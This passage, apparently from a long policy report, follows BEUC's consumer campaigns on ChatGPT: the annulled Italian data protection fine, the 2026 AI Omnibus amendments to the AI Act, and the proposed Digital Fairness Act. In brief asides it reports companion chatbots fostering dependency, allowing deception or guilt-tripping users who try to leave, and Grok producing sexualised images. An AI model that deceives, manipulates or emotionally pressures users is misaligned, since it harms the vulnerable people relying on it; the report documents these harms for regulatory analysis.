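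The Garante had argued that the one-stop shop covers only ongoing infringements. It had sent those to Ireland and punished only infringements that had ended before February 2024. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national authorities. The opinion requires an authority to transfer a pending case when a company sets up a base elsewhere in the EU. Its stated subject is "mainly" continuing infringements, and the court reasoned that "mainly" does not exclude finished ones.

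*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the *European Law Blog*, rejects the court's reasoning on jurisdiction and warns that the ruling leaves an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched. The court's position does have a practical advantage, because judges would otherwise have to examine the infringements in detail just to decide which authority was competent.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the ruling doesn't clear the company. The Garante could appeal, but Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, ends with the annulment. The questions about ChatGPT's launch now fall to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and there is no public sign that it has decided them. Its latest announcement, *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), concerns recent talks with technology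 companies about newer products and the training of related models.

### What the other authorities did

On 13 April 2023, the French data protection authority began reviewing five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from a member of parliament, and the Spanish authority announced action of its own (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). The authority in the German state of Hesse shared the Garante's concerns but warned against hasty assessments (Clyde & Co, 2023, *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond*). Poland's authority investigated after a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life.

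The EDPB set up a taskforce that April to coordinate these cases. The timing rules out BEUC's June action as a cause, and the French and Polish cases came from individual complaints. BEUC's March statement may have added to the pressure, but nothing shows that it prompted any of these investigations.

The investigations produced very little formal enforcement. The taskforce's report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views, because the national investigations were still open. The court in Rome noted that other authorities had since sent their files to Ireland. By March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted the annulled Italian fine as Europe's only final GDPR decision about the launch of ChatGPT. The forum credits the investigations with pushing OpenAI to set up a European base and a dedicated privacy policy. That is plausible, but OpenAI incorporated its Irish company on 24 March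 2023, before the Garante's order.

BEUC wrote to the CPC network and the Consumer Safety Network, but there is no public sign that either opened an investigation into ChatGPT because of the letters, or that a national consumer or safety authority ordered changes to it after the June alerts. Some authorities may have made confidential enquiries. There is also no clear public record of how the Commission answered BEUC.

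On 3 July, Da Re, a member of the European Parliament, took up the June alerts in question E-002100/2023, *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection* (Da Re, 2023). Da Re asked the Commission how it would set up research to protect consumers from AI and what else it planned to do. The question repeated the mistake about 13 EU countries. Da Re did not ask whether any authority had started an investigation, so even a full answer might not have revealed what became of BEUC's letters.

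The US FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023, as BEUC noted that October. The investigation followed a complaint from CAIDP, though the complaint may not have prompted it. The FTC is not known to have published any findings, and BEUC had no formal role in the case.

### Was there "no chance" of EU action?

Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, told Meyer on the day of BEUC's first appeal that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against OpenAI while the AI Act was under negotiation. He was right if "acting" means enforcement, since no EU body had ordered OpenAI to do anything by the time negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The EDPB's taskforce was an EU-level response, but it only coordinated national authorities.

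The prediction was less useful for judging whether BEUC's call was worth making. National authorities had most of the relevant powers, and the Garante used its own almost immediately. At EU level, the AI Act negotiations may not have been the main obstacle, since neither of the networks BEUC wrote to could fine OpenAI.

EU-level supervision of ChatGPT came more than three years after BEUC's call, under the Digital Services Act, which BEUC's two April letters had not asked the networks to enforce. On 31 August 2026, The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the service faced additional obligations under the act, which requires very large services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and to undergo independent audits every year.

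### Later cases against chatbots

BEUC's members have since reported at least one chatbot to a regulator. In January 2025 Euroconsumers and the Italian group Altroconsumo, then still a BEUC member, reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to the Garante. The authority blocked DeepSeek within days, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. It is unclear whether the report prompted the ban.

The Garante has also fined two makers of companion chatbots. In May 2025 it fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million because Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The fine was for data protection failures and doesn't establish that Replika damaged anyone's mental health. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000 for similar failings, after opening an inquiry on its own initiative, according to Il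 Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. SAICC's complaint against Chai was not a BEUC action.

BEUC's own recent work on companion chatbots has consisted of research. For its 2026 report with Sciences Po, testers posed as vulnerable users of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. My AI restricted some features for young people but still worried the testers. Such tests can show how a chatbot behaves, but not how many real users it harms.

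In the report, BEUC also found that existing law was harder to apply to companion chatbots than its 2023 appeals had implied. It considered the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive outdated for digital products. It also doubted that the AI Act's ban on manipulation would cover many of these chatbots, because the ban requires "significant harm" and psychological dependency may not qualify.

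## The reopening of the AI Act and the turn to consumer law, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the argument over the AI Act moved from consumer safety to the European economy. Critics thought the Act's demands were holding European companies back. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues for lighter rules in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo writes that the Union helps nobody if it regulates away its own AI industry, and that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with them. Raposo adds that such rules don't necessarily protect people better, since authorities may apply them inconsistently.

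After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Reyna replied that consumer protection was not holding European AI back. BEUC later added that looser rules would mostly benefit the non-European companies that already dominate the data industry. Raposo thus expects the largest companies to win because the rules are complicated, while BEUC expects them to win because the EU is relaxing the rules. Neither Raposo's essay nor BEUC's main paper on the subject measures what the Act costs European companies, so it is hard to say who is right.

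### The AI Omnibus and BEUC's six objections

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend several digital laws at once. The part that amended the AI Act became known as the AI Omnibus. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules that the EU had adopted only a year earlier. BEUC had already signed an open letter in July 2025 against delaying or reopening the Act. In February 2026 it set out six objections to the proposal and complained that the Commission had not assessed its impact.

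BEUC's first objection was about sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. The Commission wanted to extend this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. BEUC argued that companies would judge for themselves whether they needed the data, and would be tempted to reuse it for training. But it is hard to find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. BEUC answered that other methods exist, though the one study it cited concerns algorithmic trading, which is very different from making decisions about people.

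BEUC had a better case on registration. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register self-exempted systems in an EU database because it considered the duty a burden. BEUC pointed out that without these entries nobody could see how often companies exempted themselves, or in which sectors. The burden is also small, because providers have to write down their reasons for the exemption anyway.

The Commission also wanted to give mid-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones get, such as simpler documentation and lower fines. According to BEUC, these companies have between 250 and 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. BEUC argued that duties should depend on the risk of a system rather than the size of its maker, since a mid-sized company's credit-scoring software can affect many people. The same argument would count against concessions for small companies, but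 BEUC accepted those in general, except for high-risk systems.

The Act required providers and deployers to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed that governments only encourage this. BEUC replied that poorly trained staff are less able to notice discrimination or misuse, and that consumers can't enforce a rule that only encourages training.

BEUC was more positive about enforcement. It welcomed stronger powers for the Commission's AI Office, which it thought could make supervision more efficient, but doubted that the office had enough staff. It also worried that equality bodies and similar authorities would have to request companies' documents through a market surveillance authority, which could slow them down.

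BEUC's last objection was to delaying the high-risk duties. Under the Commission's plan, these would start only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, or on fixed final dates if it never did. BEUC wanted to keep the original timetable, or at least to make any delay unconditional and non-renewable. It blamed the late standards largely on the industry that was asking for more time. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts more of the blame on governments. Standards are voluntary, so the Act can apply without them. But it can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and some countries had not fully set these up.

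### The fight over which products to cover

In March 2026 a larger dispute began over AI in products that other laws already regulate. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, must meet the AI Act's own requirements. Very little of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the law for each sector.

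Parliament's position of 26 March would have moved every law in Section A to Section B. BEUC warned the same day, in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), that this could take children's toys, smartwatches and medical devices out of the Act's direct scope. A negotiating paper by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, recorded "no support in the Council" for the change at a meeting on 1 April. BEUC's recommendations for the trilogue, *AI Omnibus*, urged negotiators in April to leave the Act's scope and classification rules unchanged.

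Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. On 7 May they reached a deal that moved only machinery to Section B of the annex. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

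The table compares BEUC's demands with the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). Article numbers refer to the amended AI Act.

| BEUC's demand | The adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to high-risk duties | Article 113 delays them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Refused |
| Any delay to be unconditional | Article 113 sets fixed dates | Obtained |
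| Toys and medical devices to stay in the Act's direct scope | Annex I keeps them in Section A | Obtained |
| Machinery to stay there too | Annex I moves it to Section B | Refused |
| No weakening of the Act's link with product laws | Article 2(13) provides for delegated acts that limit some duties | Refused |
| Detailed registration of self-exempted systems | Providers must still register, but with less information | Partly obtained |
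| Sensitive data for bias checks only in exceptional cases | Article 4a covers all AI systems, but only where "strictly necessary" | Partly obtained |
| No new concessions for mid-sized companies | Articles 11 and 99 give them simpler documents and lower fines | Mostly refused |
| Companies to ensure staff AI literacy | Article 4 makes them support it, without guaranteeing any level | Partly obtained |
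| Clear powers and enough resources for the AI Office | Articles 64 and 75a to 75d provide for both, subject to the EU budget | Obtained |

The delay will still have effects after it ends, because under Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches credit-scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If public authorities use the software, however, the deadline is August 2030. BEUC had opposed extending this grace period, and it wanted consumers to have the right to an explanation from the original date. The Omnibus doesn't explicitly postpone that right, but the right depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the Omnibus does postpone. Consumers may therefore be unable to use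 the right before December 2027.

The reduced registration removes much of what BEUC valued in the database. Providers no longer have to give a short summary of why they consider a system exempt, or list the countries where they offer it. They must still state which legal conditions for exemption they rely on. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has exempted its system, but have little information to judge whether the exemption was justified.

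The Omnibus also narrows the definition of high-risk for products that stay in Section A. AI that serves only convenience or user assistance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Many smartwatches may therefore be exempt, although the law on radio equipment remains in Section A. AI toys are not automatically high-risk either.

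In its reaction to the deal, *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC said the EU could later exempt certain systems through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in a law. This is only partly right. The Commission may limit particular duties, but only where a product law gives equal or better protection, and Parliament or the Council can block the result within three months. However, the Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, whereas BEUC presented them as a possibility. BEUC also said the new rule on using sensitive data to correct bias permits "uncontrolled processing", but companies must meet six conditions, including deleting the data once they have corrected the bias. No independent body has to check beforehand that companies meet these conditions.

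The Commission must add AI requirements to EU machinery law by August 2028, with protection consistent with the AI Act. BEUC's fear of a gap will be justified only if those requirements are late or weak.

The Omnibus also changes who would handle a complaint about ChatGPT under the AI Act. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. BEUC had wanted national authorities to be able to open cases themselves where the Commission did not act. Instead, national authorities can only ask the AI Office to open a case, and it must answer within four months.

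### The ban on "nudification" tools

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. BEUC cautiously welcomed the idea in March. In April it still wanted the Act to ban additional harmful practices, but warned that a badly drafted ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models, whose developers have little control over other people's copies.

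The final text partly meets this concern. It prohibits a provider from selling a system only if the system is meant to produce such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Which precautions are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it is open-source. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images. It remains unclear how hard a model's safeguards must be to remove before removing them counts as a significant change.

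By June, BEUC had dropped its reservations. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), it called the ban welcome but "long overdue" and linked it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot that people had used on the social network X to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A grace period for generative systems launched before August ended the same day, so their providers must now also mark the systems' output as artificial.

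### Verdicts on the Omnibus

The Commission presented the Omnibus as simplification, and according to its recitals, the adopted law does not reduce the level of protection the AI Act aims for. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when people refused credit by an AI system will lack the safeguards due in August 2026. BEUC's judgement was more mixed than the title of its press release suggests. It acknowledged that the negotiations had blocked the most harmful changes, but regretted the outcome and criticised the rushed process.

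The digital rights group EDRi went further and asked Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it argued that if the EU reopens laws before they apply, powerful companies will treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. EDRi also worried that machinery law protects workers from physical harm but not from constant monitoring or an excessive pace of work. It recognised that nudification tools cause harm, but thought the popular ban on them should not distract from the rest of the deal.

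Raposo praised the ban for closing a real gap but found most of the other changes cosmetic. In Raposo's view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay only prolongs uncertainty. Raposo also objects that the same technical standards must suit hospitals, schools and the police, and that few bodies are qualified to assess a product under several laws at once. These are good objections to how the Act works, but they don't show that its aims are excessive. Clearer standards and more assessors would address them without removing any protection that BEUC wants to keep.

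### Training AI on personal data

The other part of the November 2025 package, the Digital Omnibus, would amend data protection and privacy law. BEUC mainly objects to a proposal that would let companies rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, to develop and train AI. A company that relies on this ground does not need consent, but its interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned.

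BEUC argues that companies could then build AI from consumers' data without asking them, and that people would find it harder to learn what had happened to their data or to challenge it. The European Data Protection Board had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify training AI, so the change is less radical than it may sound. But stating this clearly in the law would make companies more confident in relying on it. Asking everyone whose words appear in a training set scraped from the web would be close to impossible, so a strict consent rule would probably prevent much of the training on such data. BEUC has also asked lawmakers to use the Digital Omnibus to strengthen the safeguards for sensitive data. The proposal had not become law when BEUC commented on it at the end of June 2026.

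### The Digital Fairness Act

While defending the AI Act, BEUC also asked for stronger consumer law. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, it argued that EU law did not deal adequately with unfair practices online. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The Commission estimates that the act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

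BEUC announced its support the day before publication in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. It wanted clear limits on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. To support this, it cited a 2022 study for the Commission, which found at least one manipulative design feature on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The figure doesn't measure how much harm these features do.

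EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposal article by article. Article 10 would ban traders from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This could help with companion chatbots that, for instance, make users feel guilty when they try to leave, because Article 10 does not require the "significant harm" that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. However, a company might argue that what a chatbot says is not part of its "interface".

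The rules on personalisation are narrower than BEUC's demands. Article 12 would stop traders from using profiling to target adverts at people they know to be minors, or from using sensitive data to target anyone. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling only if they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find this out. Article 13 alone would not stop an insurer from charging ordinary adults more because they seem unlikely to switch, a practice BEUC complained about in 2021. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

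The proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi. It is less clear how well the proposal would protect people who let an agent shop for them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that AI agents and personalised prices need further study before anyone can tell whether the protection is high enough.

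Domínguez de Olazábal credits the Commission for the proposal but thinks it leaves too much to users. For example, the Commission wants to let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026), but this helps only those who find and use the option.

### Giving the Commission power to fine

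The Commission also proposed a new regulation for the CPC network, which currently cannot impose fines. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these powers are a main reason for turning the 2005 directive into a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. National authorities could still impose their own fines.

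BEUC expects the reform to give organisations that send alerts to the network a clearer and larger role. It had called for an update together with the retail federation EuroCommerce and BusinessEurope, its opponent on much of the AI Act. If the Commission had held these powers in 2023, BEUC could have taken its concerns about ChatGPT to a body able to fine OpenAI, but BEUC would still have had to show that the chatbot's false answers broke consumer law.

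Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the package when the Commission published it. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, giving companies little time to redesign their websites and apps.
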